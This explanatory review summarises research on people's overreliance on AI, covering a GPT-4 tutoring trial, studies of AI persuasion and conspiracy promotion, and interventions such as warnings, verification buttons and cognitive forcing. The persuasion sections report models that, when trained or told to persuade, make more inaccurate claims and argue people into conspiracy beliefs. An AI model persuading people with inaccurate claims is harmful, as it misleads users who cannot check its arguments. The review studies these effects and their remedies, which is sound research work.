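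In a randomised trial, Bastani and colleagues had nearly a thousand Turkish secondary school pupils practise mathematics with GPT-4, with a tutoring version of it that gave hints instead of answers, or with only their books. Pupils with plain GPT-4 did 48% better in practice than those with only books, but 17% worse in the exam that followed, where nobody had AI. Pupils with the tutoring version did 127% better in practice and about as well in the exam as those with only books. The trial is good evidence that AI can stop people from acquiring a skill and that the design of the tool matters, but it is weaker evidence about whether experienced doctors lose skills they already have.

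People who rely on AI may also become worse at judging when they themselves are right. Lack and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Cheatle and Banks that found this among people who used AI for diagnostic tasks.

### Persuasion and accuracy

In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people in Britain, and checked the accuracy of more than 460,000 claims the models made. Training a model to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and instructions about how to argue increased it by up to 27%. Where these methods made models more persuasive, they also tended to make them less accurate, so it matters more that people are easily swayed.

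The most effective instruction for persuading people was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence. Under this instruction, 62% of the claims made by one version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. This is probably because a model asked for many facts runs out of those it can produce reliably and starts generating claims that are more likely to be wrong. The quantity of evidence persuades readers, but they can't check each item during a conversation. In 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI could influence people's political opinions as effectively as expert debaters, so users can't count on being able to resist its arguments.

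In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. The models could raise belief as well as lower it, with no consistent advantage for the truth. People who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the model as more informative and collaborative, and reported more trust in AI, than people who heard the case against it.

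The truth did have some advantages. Arguments against a conspiracy theory produced more large changes of mind than arguments for it, and a later correction could undo the effect of the arguments in favour. When participants wrote mock social media posts, arguments against had a large beneficial effect, while those in favour had little effect. Jones and colleagues found that true answers were easier to defend only when the person was already very confident of her own answer. This suggests that people can resist a false argument if they already know enough about the subject, but those who ask a chatbot because they don't may lack that protection.

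Limits on the model protected people better than their own defences did. When Costello and colleagues told the models to use only accurate information, they became much less effective at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them at all. The case for a conspiracy depends on false claims, so a model that can't make them has little to argue with. This protects people only if whoever runs the model wants it to be accurate.

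### What has changed people's behaviour

An intervention that only makes people more suspicious can do harm. Suppose a system is right on 90 of 100 questions and a user accepts every answer. After a general warning, she rejects 20 answers at random and relies on her memory for those, which is right half the time. She gets 82 right instead of 90. A useful intervention has to make her reject wrong answers more often than right ones.

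In *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024), Nahar, Seo and colleagues showed 419 people genuine answers and answers with minor or major hallucinations. A warning led people to rate the hallucinated answers as less accurate but did not lower their ratings of the genuine ones. Perhaps it made people read more closely, which helps when a careful reader can see the errors. It would help less with a wrong date or dose that looks like a right one.

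Liao and Sundar compared a small warning icon with a button that let people verify the answer. Clicking the button was optional for some people and compulsory for others. The icon alone did not lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked the button. Nearly half of those given the choice clicked it. If verifying made people 40 percentage points less likely to accept a false claim, for example, an optional button that half of them used would cut acceptance by 20 points overall. The real benefit may be smaller, because people who choose to click are probably already more suspicious.

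The people who don't click may be the same ones every time. Yazan and colleagues found that whether people checked depended mainly on the user, with some always checking and others never doing so. People who consulted additional AI sources were more accurate, though this could be because careful people are more likely both to consult more sources and to answer accurately.

Another approach is to make people think before they see the AI's answer, for instance by asking them to commit to their own. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that such "cognitive forcing" reduced overreliance more than explanations did. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, so companies competing for users have little reason to adopt them. The benefit went mainly to people who enjoy effortful thinking, who were already the hardest to persuade in the experiments by Jones and colleagues.

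It is hard to reduce overreliance on AI without making people reject more of its correct advice. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) found that people who always saw a second opinion beside the AI's recommendation accepted fewer wrong recommendations but also rejected more right ones. When people could choose whether to see a second opinion, overreliance sometimes fell without them rejecting more right recommendations.

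Telling people the correct answers reduced both misplaced trust and misplaced distrust more than any other intervention covered here. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, trust in the chatbot with a bad record was 27 points lower with feedback than without it, and trust in the one with a good record was 29 points higher. Outside a laboratory, people often learn the correct answer late or never, but an employer could provide some of this feedback. Airport security software inserts images of fake weapons into X-rays of real luggage and then shows screeners whether they missed one. A hospital could do the same with old cases whose diagnosis is certain, including some that the AI gets wrong.
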